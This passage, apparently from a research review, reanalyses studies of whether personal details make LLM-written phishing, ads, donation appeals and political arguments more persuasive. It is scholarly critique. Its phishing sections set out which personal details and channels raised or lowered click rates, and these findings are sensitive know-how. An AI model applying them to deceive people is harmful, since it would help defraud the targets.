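The click rates with public information are recalculated from the clicks and deliveries in the paper's appendix, so they differ slightly from some of the published figures. The published 10.0% for LLM-tailored emails is a share of all emails sent, while the published 3.9% is a share of emails delivered. Using only delivered emails raises the LLM-tailored rate to 10.4%.

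The trial does not establish why people without public information clicked less. Fewer of the emails sent to this group arrived, so some of them may rarely use their university account. Whatever the reason, including them lowers the click rate for generic emails, and that drop is not evidence about the effect of tailoring.

Among people with public information, 32 of 547 (5.9%) clicked on a generic email. In a like-for-like comparison, the click rate for LLM-tailored emails was about 4.5 percentage points higher, or 1.8 times as high. Allowing for chance, the true ratio is probably between about 1.25 and 2.5, so tailoring very likely raised clicks but did not come close to tripling them.

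Comparing the LLM's tailored emails only with its generic one is arguably fairer still, because the writing styles are more alike. The ratio is then 1.5, with a plausible range from just under 1 to about 2.4. If tailoring had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 or 7 times in 100, slightly above the usual cutoff of 5 in 100 for statistical significance. The weakness of this comparison is its small control group, where three or four more clicks would have changed the ratio noticeably.

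### Why larger profiles did worse

One might expect emails to become more convincing as the writer learns more about the recipient. In Braunschweig the people with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as everyone else. The comparison with generic emails, again a recalculation from the published counts, shows how little tailoring gained with them:

| Length of profile | Tailored by LLM | Generic (both emails) | Difference | Ratio |
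|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12.7% | 5.5% | 7.2 points | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 5.4 points | 1.8 |
| Large | 6.3% | 5.5% | 0.9 points | 1.2 |

Each generic rate is based on only 10 to 12 clicks, so the ratios are rough. The drop in the tailored column is much too large to be due to chance.

Czybik and colleagues attribute the drop to how the LLMs handled the information. They argue that an LLM given few facts repeated them directly and kept the email focused, while one given many paraphrased, left out specifics and drifted off topic. To support this, they measured how many words carried over from one stage to the next. Similarity between the source text and the profile fell from about 0.40 for small profiles to 0.28 for medium and 0.20 for large ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median email reused 18% of the words in a small or medium profile and 17% of those in a large one.

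These measurements only weakly support the explanation. Similarity fell most between small and medium profiles, where the click rate hardly changed, and less between medium and large ones, where the click rate halved. A drop from 18% to 17% seems too small to halve the number of clicks. Longer profiles also contain more words to reuse. Small profiles had at most 476 tokens (words or pieces of words) and large ones at least 657, so reusing 18% of a small profile gives at most about 86 tokens, while reusing 17% of a large one gives at least about 112. By this measure, emails based on large profiles probably contained more material about the person.

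The difference may come from the people themselves, because the team did not randomly assign profile length. Someone with a large web presence at a university is often a senior academic, and senior academics get a steady stream of dubious conference invitations. They might have learned to ignore such emails while remaining as likely as anyone to click on a password notice or a staff survey. That would explain why they clicked on generic emails at a normal rate and only on tailored ones at a low rate. Longer profiles may also have contained more mistakes, since the team noticed that the LLMs sometimes combined information about people with similar names.

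Researchers could separate these explanations by taking people with long profiles and randomly giving the LLM either the whole profile or a few facts from it. If messages based on a few facts got more clicks, too much information would be the problem. Until someone runs that test, the Braunschweig result is a good reason to doubt that more data always helps an attacker, but it is weak evidence that a large public profile protects anyone.

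### Theme, sender and writer

Even the like-for-like comparison does not isolate the effect of personal details, because the tailored emails also differed from the generic ones in topic. The LLM's generic email asked staff to fill in a survey on the university's internal communication, and the human-written one was the password notice. The tailored emails were mostly conference invitations, seminar announcements, requests to collaborate and administrative messages. They came from invented senders whom the LLM had matched to the recipient's field. An invitation to speak at a conference might attract more clicks than a survey on internal communication even if everyone received the same one. In the earlier experiment on 7,225 undergraduates, changing only the theme of a generic email raised the click rate far above the average.

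Choosing a theme and a sender to suit each person also uses personal details. A fraudster has no reason to care whether the biologist clicked because the email mentioned her reef survey or because she likes conferences, so estimates of harm should measure the combined effect of the theme, sender and personal facts. To test whether a true fact about someone makes a false story more believable, the trial would also have needed a control, such as the same conference invitation without the personal facts.

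Interest may have mattered as well as credibility. In an optional questionnaire after clicking, 14 recipients of the LLM's tailored emails rated their motives from 0 to 5. Curiosity averaged 4.0 and avoiding problems averaged 1.4. This is weak evidence because so few people answered, but it matches the result for the students who clicked on the party pictures.

The human writer's results suggest that skill matters a great deal too. A senior researcher in phishing and security spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing, with the same information and list of senders as the LLMs. Of the 99 people who received the researcher's emails, 24 clicked. With so few emails, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is above the LLMs' 10.4%. The team picked the recipients at random from everyone with public information, so the researcher's targets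 should have been no more gullible than the LLMs' targets.

An expert got more than twice as many clicks from the same facts, so it is hard to give a single figure for how much personal details add. The click rate for tailored emails was 1.5 times that for generic emails when LLMs wrote both, and 4.9 times when humans did. However, the human comparison is especially uneven because it set new emails by an expert against a familiar training template. Czybik and colleagues treat the human's 24.2% as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. That seems too confident, because one person's results with seven minutes per email don't establish the limit of what is possible.

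### Which details help, and which give the sender away

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) at Brigham Young University asked 180 working Americans for facts about their jobs and had the LLM GPT-4o write each of them eight phishing emails, with four levels of personal detail. Two emails used only the name of the workplace, two added the person's name and job title, two more added the person's responsibilities, and the last two added a colleague's first name and a project they shared. Participants knew that the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

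With only the workplace, people said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. Adding a name and title raised this to 36.4%, and adding responsibilities left it at 36.3%. With the colleague and the project it reached 43.0%, and only this last level was clearly different from the first. The reported odds ratio between the first and last levels is 2.29, which sounds like more than a doubling. In plain terms the gain is 11 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.35. (The odds ratio comes from a statistical model that compares each person with themselves. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.6.)

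Mentioning the colleague seems to have mattered most. In 300 of the 358 emails at the highest level, a named sender mentioned the colleague, and people said they would open the link in 47.3% of those. The published percentages imply a rate of only about 21% for the other 58, even though GPT-4o had the same facts available. The two sets of emails may have differed in other ways, since how the colleague's name was used was left to GPT-4o, and 58 is a small number. But the pattern resembles the Indiana experiment, where knowing who the targets' friends were was enough to get passwords from most targets.

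Personal details also affected the responses of people who would not open the link. The share of them who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, a tailored email may take longer to stop, even when most recipients see through it, because fewer of them report it.

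These stated intentions are a poor guide to actual clicks because participants knew the messages were fake. The comparison between levels is more useful than the percentages, since the same people judged every level under the same conditions.

*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same university, tested text messages. Each of 25 people sorted 12 messages written for them, half by GPT-4 and half by students, and marked the point at which they would stop clicking. They said they would click on 38% of messages about their job, compared with 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about something they had posted on social media. Every message used some personal detail, so the study cannot show what details add over a generic text. It does suggest that a fact about someone's work is more useful to an attacker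 than a fact about their hobby, perhaps because people are used to requests from strangers at work.

People said they would click on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students'. The difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.43, plausible range 0.85 to 2.45). The team also calculated an 80.3% probability that GPT-4's messages were better at getting clicks by any margin. Two news reports presented this probability as a share of cases, which is a much stronger claim. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported in September 2026 that AI matched or outperformed humans "in 80% of cases", and Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) reported that AI did as well or better around 80% of the time. The messages were also old by then, since the students had written theirs in early 2023.

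KSL also reported that people are 2.3 times more likely to click messages that mention a coworker than messages from a generic organization. That figure appears to be the odds ratio between the highest and lowest levels of detail in the email study. The share who said they would open the link was 47.3% for emails in which a named sender mentioned a coworker and 31.0% for emails from a department or organization, a ratio of 1.5. Nobody in either study clicked on a live phishing link.

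Other researchers have also avoided sending real attacks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) showed one group three LLM-written emails based on social media data and another group three real phishing emails from an industry archive, then compared how suspicious the emails seemed. This is a reasonable test of whether LLMs write convincing emails, but it cannot separate the effect of the personal facts from the effect of the better prose. The SpearSim experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the facts by giving some message writers more information about their target than others. According to Francia and colleagues, the better-informed writers deceived more people.

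Some Brigham Young participants also said they were put off by details that were nearly right. One email told someone to grab their lesson plans, and the person commented in the survey, "I don't do lesson plans". Another mentioned an events team that did not exist. In the text-message study, someone who had given up dancing found it odd to get an offer for dancers, and another person distrusted a message about Instagram because they had no account there. About a third of the 329 comments on personal relevance in the email study described it as a reason for suspicion.

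Messages with correct personal details could still fail to convince people if they came through the wrong channel. People said that a colleague would have used Microsoft Teams, that a friend would have phoned, or that their employer never sends security warnings by text. In the email study, 58 of the 62 comments about the channel were negative. A convincing pretext depends on the same judgements about who would know what and how they would say it. A fraudster who knows a person's job title but not how their office works can easily get these judgements wrong.

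## Matching one-way messages to the person

Phishers use personal details mainly to pass for someone the reader would trust. Advertisers, charities and political campaigns usually write under their own names, so they use personal details to make the offer or argument more appealing. In ads, donation appeals and short political texts, they have to guess in advance what will appeal to the reader, because the reader cannot reply.

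The matching hypothesis holds that a message persuades better when it fits the reader's personality, values or group. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) traces it to psychologists of the 1950s, who thought people hold attitudes because those attitudes serve a purpose. On this view, someone who volunteers to meet professional contacts should respond to an appeal about networking, while someone who volunteers out of altruism should respond to one about the benefits to society.

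Matching can help only if different messages work best for different people. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers have disputed this assumption. Suppose that out of every 1,000 extraverts, a lively ad sells to 12 and a quiet ad to 8, and out of every 1,000 introverts, the lively ad sells to 10 and the quiet ad to 9. The two groups respond differently, but the lively ad sells to more people in both, so the seller should send it to everyone and gains nothing from knowing who is an introvert.

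### Facebook ads matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field test, which reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target users by personality directly, so the team used a database of people who had taken a personality test and shared their Facebook Likes. People who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverted. The team picked ten Likes typical of each end of a trait and aimed ads at users associated with them, so it guessed each person's personality from a single Like.

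In the first trial, a British beauty retailer advertised to women for a week. The team showed ads suited to extraverts and ads suited to introverts to both groups. In the second trial, it did the same for a crossword app, with ads suited to high or low openness to experience, which is a preference for novelty over convention. The rates below are recalculated from the published counts.

| Product and audience | Sales or installs per 100,000, matching ad | Sales or installs per 100,000, mismatched ad | Ratio |
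|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, introverted women | 15.9 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Beauty products, extraverted women | 14.4 | 11.4 | 1.3 |
| Crossword app, people low in openness | 956 | 415 | 2.3 |
| Crossword app, people high in openness | 478 | 537 | 0.9 |

Across both audiences, women were 1.54 times as likely to buy beauty products after seeing a matching ad, which amounts to about 5 extra purchases per 100,000 women. The retailer still benefited, spending about £8 on advertising per purchase with matching ads and between £10 and £16 with mismatched ones. For the crossword app, matching ads increased installs only among people low in openness. People high in openness installed it slightly less often after seeing the ad meant for them, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

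In the third trial, the team advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, whose Likes suggested they were introverted. The company's usual ad promised intense action, while the tailored one presented the game as a way to relax after a hard day. The tailored ad raised installs from 0.32% to 0.37% of people reached. The trial had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the relaxing ad may simply have been better for any audience, although the team reports further analyses suggesting that this doesn't fully explain the result.

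Sharp and colleagues argued that these findings refuted psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected that reading in *Reply to Sharp et al*. But the ratio of 1.54 makes the technique sound more powerful than it was, since the retailer had to reach about 19,000 women with a matching ad instead of a mismatched one to make one extra sale.

### Who saw which ad

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) made a more basic objection, that Facebook's delivery system rather than chance decided who saw which ad. The system predicts which users will respond to an ad and shows it to them, so the women who saw matching ads may have been more likely to buy anyway than those who saw mismatched ones. Matz's team replied that this was highly unlikely to explain its results.

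The design of the first two trials gives that reply some support. If Facebook had found keener shoppers for the extraverted ads, those ads would have sold more to both audiences, and averaging over the two audiences would have largely cancelled the advantage. Facebook would have had to find keener shoppers specifically when the ad matched the audience to produce the results. That is harder to imagine but still possible, since a system that predicts responses may be more accurate for some combinations of ad and audience than for others.

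The published counts leave room for doubt. Among people low in openness, 18,210 saw the matching crossword ad and only 8,926 saw the mismatched one. Chance alone would not split an audience so unevenly, though unequal budgets might. The beauty ads are also puzzling, because the same share of women (0.33%) clicked on the matching and mismatched ads. The entire gain came from purchases on the retailer's website after the click. If matching made the ads more appealing, one would expect more women to click. The matching ads may have attracted more serious shoppers, or Facebook may have shown them to more serious shoppers.

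The team's results held after it adjusted for users' age, but this kind of adjustment cannot settle the question. Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, explain that an ad partly determines which audience it reaches, so adjusting for the audience introduces a new bias. They propose an experiment that separates the delivery system's response from the ad's own effect, and they tried it on Meta, which owns Facebook.

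Their campaign compared an ordinary ad with a version that included text aimed at women, and with a hybrid in which the delivery system received the data for the women's version while users saw the ordinary ad. Any difference between the hybrid and the ordinary ad had to come from the system. The system's response raised women's share of the audience by 2.07 percentage points, and showing users the text lowered it by 0.68 points. A test of only the first two versions would have found a rise of just 1.39 points, which would have looked like an effect of the text.

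This confirms that the mechanism Eckles and colleagues described is real, but doesn't show that it was large enough to explain the 2017 results. If 2% of an audience changes, the newcomers have to buy about 25 times as often as everyone else to raise sales by half. But Meta's system selects people by how likely they are to respond, so it could change the share of keen shoppers much more than the share of women. Because the Facebook trials lacked random assignment, they remain suggestive evidence for matching.

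### The benefit of a match and the harm of a mismatch

Smaller experiments can assign messages at random. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants, on messages matched to people's motivations, such as their goals, needs and values. Receiving a matching message had an average correlation of 0.20 with being persuaded, with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.22. If persuasion follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who got the matching message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who got the comparison message about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Other kinds of matching, such as by age, usually have average correlations below 0.10, which corresponds to less than 56%.

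A persuader working from personal data would probably have a smaller effect than the 0.20 average. Effects were larger when messages matched a person's situation than when they matched lasting traits, and larger when experimenters created the motivation than when they measured an existing one. A persuader with only personal data usually has to rely on lasting traits, and has to infer them.

The apparent benefit of matching also depended on the comparison message, and was largest against messages that conflicted with people's motivations. But a persuader who knows nothing about a reader can send a neutral message instead. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, point out that experiments often confuse comparisons against neutral messages with comparisons against conflicting ones. If liberals prefer an appeal to liberal values over an appeal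 to conservative values, the liberal appeal may have won them over, or the conservative one may have put them off.

One experiment tested this with 1,101 American adults, about a third each liberal, moderate and conservative. The harm from politically mismatched messages was greater than the benefit from matching ones. In another experiment, 689 people read about a volunteer organization. They were less willing to join when the message clashed with their reasons for volunteering, and the effect was stronger when the reason mattered more to them.

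The beauty and crossword trials compared matching ads only with mismatched ones, so their results may overstate what a seller gains over a generic ad. Suppose a matching ad sells to 15 women in 100,000, a generic ad to 13 and a mismatched ad to 10. The matching ad does 1.5 times as well as the mismatched one but only 1.15 times as well as the generic one. Among the 2017 trials, only the puzzle game trial used the company's standard ad as the comparison, and it had the smallest gain in sales or installs, a ratio of about 1.15.

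### The first tests with language models

Matching used to require someone to write a separate message for every type of reader. LLMs removed almost all of that work, and several teams tested whether the generated messages were persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports positive results from four studies with a total of 1,788 participants.

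In one of them, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for opposite ends of a personality trait, and 471 people rated which ad in each pair was more effective. With each standard deviation increase in extraversion, people's ratings shifted 0.29 standard deviations towards the extraverts' ad. The shift was 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and zero for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI system had written the ads for particular personalities made no detectable difference. Because everyone compared a matching ad with a mismatched one, the study cannot show what matching adds to a good generic ad. It also didn't test whether the ads led people to buy a phone.

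Studies of political messages have had mixed results. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated messages matched to their personality as more persuasive. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that this advantage persisted despite pop-up warnings. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no advantage for political messages that an LLM had tailored to individuals over generic messages from the same LLM.

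Tappin and colleagues (2023) found that choosing a political message by one attribute of the reader brought a useful gain, while further attributes added little. If that holds more widely, a persuader who knows one telling fact about someone, such as their politics, would gain little from a full profile. Kellogg Insight suggests that combining traits could add more, since LLMs can handle far more information than human writers and most experiments so far have matched messages to only one trait. That is reasonable, but the Braunschweig phishing trial is a reason not to assume that longer profiles produce better messages.

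LLMs may also have made personalization less valuable by improving generic messages. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments comparing AI-generated ads with human-made ones. In the first, originally published in 2024, 400 people compared ads by an LLM and by human experts, tailored to high openness or high neuroticism (a tendency to worry). They preferred the LLM's ads 51.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

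In the second, 800 people compared ads that used broadly effective appeals, such as expert authority, popularity and scarcity. They preferred the AI-generated ads 59.1% of the time overall, and 63.0% when the appeal was to authority. They were about 21 percentage points less likely to choose an ad when they correctly identified it as AI-made.

Neither experiment compared tailored ads with generic ones, so neither measures the effect of personal details. The second shows that an AI system can make an ad more appealing than a human-made one without knowing anything about the individual reader. But it tested images as well as text, so its better result does not mean LLMs are worse at personalization than at other kinds of persuasion. Meguellati and colleagues also cite an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which AI-generated messages changed attitudes, but personalized messages did only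 modestly better than a well-written generic one.

### Personalized ads in live delivery

Most of these tests asked people for their opinions of a message. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) instead ran LLM-written ads on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom. The ads promoted a *Guardian* travel article to four audiences, and the team recorded how many of the people reached liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise interacted with each ad.

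The team picked the best ads from a large pool written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.1. Some adapted the tone to the audience. Others introduced a theme from outside the article, such as nostalgia for older people, or emphasized whatever in the article seemed most likely to interest the audience. For comparison, the team also ran a generic text and a picture with no text.

| Audience | Picture only | Generic text | Tailored tone | Added theme | Tailored emphasis |
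|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 and over | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

Across the four audiences, about 22.0% of people interacted with the tailored ads and 20.6% with the generic ones, according to a recalculation from these rates. If the tailoring had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Using its own statistical model, the team also found no general advantage for any kind of tailoring, but found that the tailored tone significantly lowered engagement among older people. They may have felt talked down to, which would be a form of the reactance that White and colleagues expected from overly personal emails.

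The picture with no text also got interactions from 20.6% of people. The generic text apparently added nothing to the picture, so there may have been little for tailoring to improve. The trial is therefore better evidence about ads that people scroll past than about messages they read closely. It also used only age and sex, which are much cruder than a person's values or stated reasons, and all the ads promoted the same article. El Fraihi and colleagues do not treat the differences as causal effects of the text, because Meta's system still selected who saw each ad.

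The text had a clearer effect on that system. In another test, the team let Meta show the ads to British users of any age or sex. Men made up 62.7% of the audience for the picture alone, but only 54.4% when the text had a tone meant for women. Emphasizing the parts of the article meant for young adults raised the share of people aged 18 to 24 from 40.9% to 49.1%. But two of the three texts tailored to older people cut the share aged 55 and over from 14.1% to about 8%.

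Tailoring can therefore become targeting even when the advertiser has no data about individual users, because the platform has that data. The platform can also steer a message away from the people it was written for. This is consistent with Kellogg Insight's May 2026 assessment that AI is, for now, more useful for targeting ads than for personalizing messages.

### When the guess is wrong

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared correctly personalized, generic and wrongly personalized messages in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each person read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and decided how to divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half.

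Each personalized post targeted one of 24 profiles that combined age, sex, politics and religiosity. For the wrongly personalized posts, the team used a profile opposing the reader's, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, correctly personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, correctly personalized posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus each, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly personalized ones. That is 23% more than generic posts received, but only about a quarter of a cent per post. Having an LLM write the post helped about as much as personalizing it correctly. LLM-written posts received an average of 13.3% each, and human-written ones 10.5%.

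Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalization worked in the second experiment because the human writers knew their readers better. In the first experiment, graduate students and other people trained in behavioural science wrote for many kinds of profiles, while in the second, ordinary Americans wrote only for people like themselves. This explanation is plausible, but the data do not confirm it. The LLM's posts were the same in both experiments, so if better human writing caused the change, the gain should have been concentrated in the human-written posts. However, the gains for human-written and LLM-written posts did not differ significantly.

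Wrong personalization lowered ratings more consistently than donations. In the second experiment, on a persuasiveness scale from 1 to 7, people rated the LLM's generic posts at 4.94, its correctly personalized posts at 4.93 and its wrongly personalized posts at 4.55. Ratings of the human-written posts hardly varied with personalization. The LLM may have used the profile more obviously than the human writers did, which would make a mistake easier to notice. In the first experiment, wrongly personalized posts also received less money than correctly personalized ones.

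These results have conflicting implications for a persuader with unreliable data. In the second experiment, a wrong guess did almost as well as a generic post in donations, so guessing is worthwhile. But in the ratings of the LLM's posts, a correct guess gained nothing and a wrong one lost 0.39 points, which suggests it is better not to personalize at all. Real mistakes should usually do less harm than these, because a persuader with some information about a person will rarely get everything wrong. The posts were aimed only at a type of person, so the experiments did not test how people react to a false statement about themselves, such as the wrong job in a phishing email.

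### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

El Fraihi and colleagues also showed the travel ads to 800 survey participants from the same four groups. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic ad as the most appealing and the one they were most likely to engage with, but on Meta it did no better than the tailored ads. Older people thought others like them would prefer the ad with the tailored tone, but older users engaged with it the least of the tailored ads.

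Part of the reason is probably that survey participants, like the people who ranked mock phishing messages, read more carefully than they otherwise would. Someone scrolling through a feed may notice only the picture. The survey also asked people to predict their own or their peers' behaviour, and people are often wrong about both. Another difference is that the delivery system chose the audience on Meta but had no part in the survey.

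People also don't always act on messages they find persuasive. In the donation experiments, the correlation between how persuasive people found a post and how much they gave to its charity was only 0.34 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The correlations were low partly because people had to divide ten cents among up to six charities and could not reward every post they liked. But people also differ in how willing they are to give money, however good the appeal.

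The early LLM studies that relied on ratings may therefore have overstated how much matching changes behaviour. Ratings can also miss an effect. In the second donation experiment, people rated the LLM's correctly personalized posts no higher than its generic ones, but correctly personalized posts as a whole received more money.

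## Tailored arguments in conversations with AI

A large set of experiments found that giving an LLM facts about the listener in advance adds very little to its persuasiveness. Much smaller early studies of GPT-4 had seemed to confirm that personal details help a persuader most in conversation. This was the expected result, because a chatbot can ask why someone opposes a tax and respond to the reason, while an advertiser has to guess.

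### Debating GPT-4

The best-known test comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Francesco Salvi and three colleagues had 900 Americans hold ten-minute online debates with either GPT-4 or another participant. Each person first stated their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The team randomly assigned them a topic, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. In half of the debates, the opponent saw this personal information, and the team told GPT-4 to use it to make its arguments more convincing. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

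People who debated GPT-4 when it had access to their personal details had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without such access (an odds ratio of 1.812). If we paired one person from each group and compared how persuasive their opponents were, equally good opponents would each come out ahead half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1. The odds ratio changes this to 1.812 to 1, so GPT-4 would come out ahead in 64.4% of pairs (1.812 divided by 2.812).

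The 64.4% figure leaves out ties, which are probably common on a five-point scale, and it is not the share of people who changed their minds. In a simpler analysis, the team found an average difference of 0.36 points between the groups on that scale. Part of this difference came from people moving further from their human opponents' positions. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, people tended to move toward the side they had just argued for.

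The 81.2% also combines two changes, because it compares an AI system that has personal details with a human who does not. The other conditions help to separate them:

| Opponent | Odds of agreeing more, compared with a human without details | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without details | +21.9% | –16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with details | –15.7% | –42.2% to +23.0% |

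An early version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), had almost the same results with 820 people. GPT-4 raised the odds by 81.7% with personal details and by 21.3% without them, which was not statistically significant.

Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 with each other isolates the effect of the details. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the details raised the odds by about 49%. The paper originally reported, in May 2025, that this difference was statistically significant, with a 4% probability of arising by chance if the details had no effect. According to *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026), that was a calculation error. The correct probability is 7%, and the plausible range runs from a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise.

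In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4 with personal details would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 69%. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison alone cannot show that personalization helped. They attribute the uncertainty to the small groups of 150 debates each, which is reasonable because the best estimate is still a sizeable gain. But the experiment is no longer good evidence that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive.

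*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) overstates what the 81% shows. It describes the study as finding that LLMs were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics, which attributes the whole gap between GPT-4 and humans to the personal details.

Human debaters are also an inconsistent baseline. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference between LLMs and humans. Results varied widely between studies, apparently depending on the model, topic and format. In Salvi's debates, the human opponents were volunteers arguing for a randomly chosen side, and those who received personal details got no extra time to work out how to use them. Their poor results with the details may be due more to the time limit than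 to a lack of ability.

### The 77,000-person study

Hackenburg and colleagues had far larger groups and made like-for-like comparisons. In their three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Each time, they talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 British political issues. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

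The team tried three ways of using personal details. The first experiment used the simplest, which was to put the person's opening rating and written reasons in the model's instructions.

For the second method, the team trained models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. About half of these conversations included details about the listener, which now covered demographic and political facts as well.

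The third method was selection. At each turn, the LLM wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The second model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion. In the personalized version, it also received details about the person.

The gain of 0.43 points on the 100-point scale is an average across all three methods, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. The same kinds of conversation without personal details moved people by 8.5 points, so the details made the models about 5% more persuasive. With groups this large, the gain is very unlikely to be chance, but several other changes mattered more:

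| Change | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with a basic prompt, compared with no persuasive conversation | +8.34 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message by it | +2.94 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, compared with the basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Giving the model personal details | +0.43 |
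| Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, compared with the basic prompt | –0.78 |
| Telling the model to draw out the listener's views before arguing, compared with the basic prompt | –1.53 |

Some methods of using personal details could work better than the average. The study's 11 estimates of the effect of personal details, which cover different experiments, models and kinds of training, range from –0.20 to 0.94 points. The two highest, 0.89 and 0.94, come from open models whose replies a second model selected. Their plausible ranges reach about 1.8 points, so a persuader who builds a system around personal details might gain noticeably more than the average. But when the team used selection with newer commercial models in the third experiment, the gain from personal details was only 0.35 points, which could easily be due to chance.

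### Facts compete with tailoring

The last two rows of the table are surprising. Appealing to someone's moral values and drawing out their views are both ways of tailoring an argument to a person, but both made the models less persuasive than telling the models to be as persuasive as they could.

A likely reason is that these approaches left less room for evidence. In the third experiment, models told to give facts made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, while models told to appeal to moral values or draw people out made only about two. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The instructions changed more than the number of claims, so this doesn't prove that the claims caused the extra persuasion, but the pattern also held when the team changed the models and their training.

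Timm and colleagues noticed something similar in their much smaller study. Their personalized chatbot spent much of each reply empathizing with people and restating their opinions, which left less space for facts. If LLMs generally do this, using personal details has a drawback as well as a benefit.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to give facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, since telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A manipulator who wants to change political opinions would apparently do better to give people many plausible claims than to collect information about them.

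### Smaller trials and what they can detect

Other teams have also failed to find a large effect, though most of their trials were too small to detect a gain of half a point.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on schools with 1,819. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their survey answers. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or interviewed them in a way meant to help them persuade themselves. All four approaches shifted opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for personal details or for conversation, although the team had expected persuasion to rise in the order listed here.

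The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they are evidence against a large gain but are compatible with the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found. They tested personal details only in a single message, so they don't show what the details would have added to the conversations.

Lin and colleagues' experiments on voters tested personalization in conversation and found no significant gain. The after-the-fact analysis that had seemed to favour personalization could only compare conversations in which the model happened to personalize more or less, and those conversations may have differed in many other ways.

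The recent result most favourable to personalisation comes from China. Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, had 813 people discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot running on DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model. The chatbot was given the person's demographics, their view of how risky such food was, both, or neither. Average attitudes rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. Neither kind of detail clearly helped alone, but people whose chatbot had both moved 0.19 points further than the control group.

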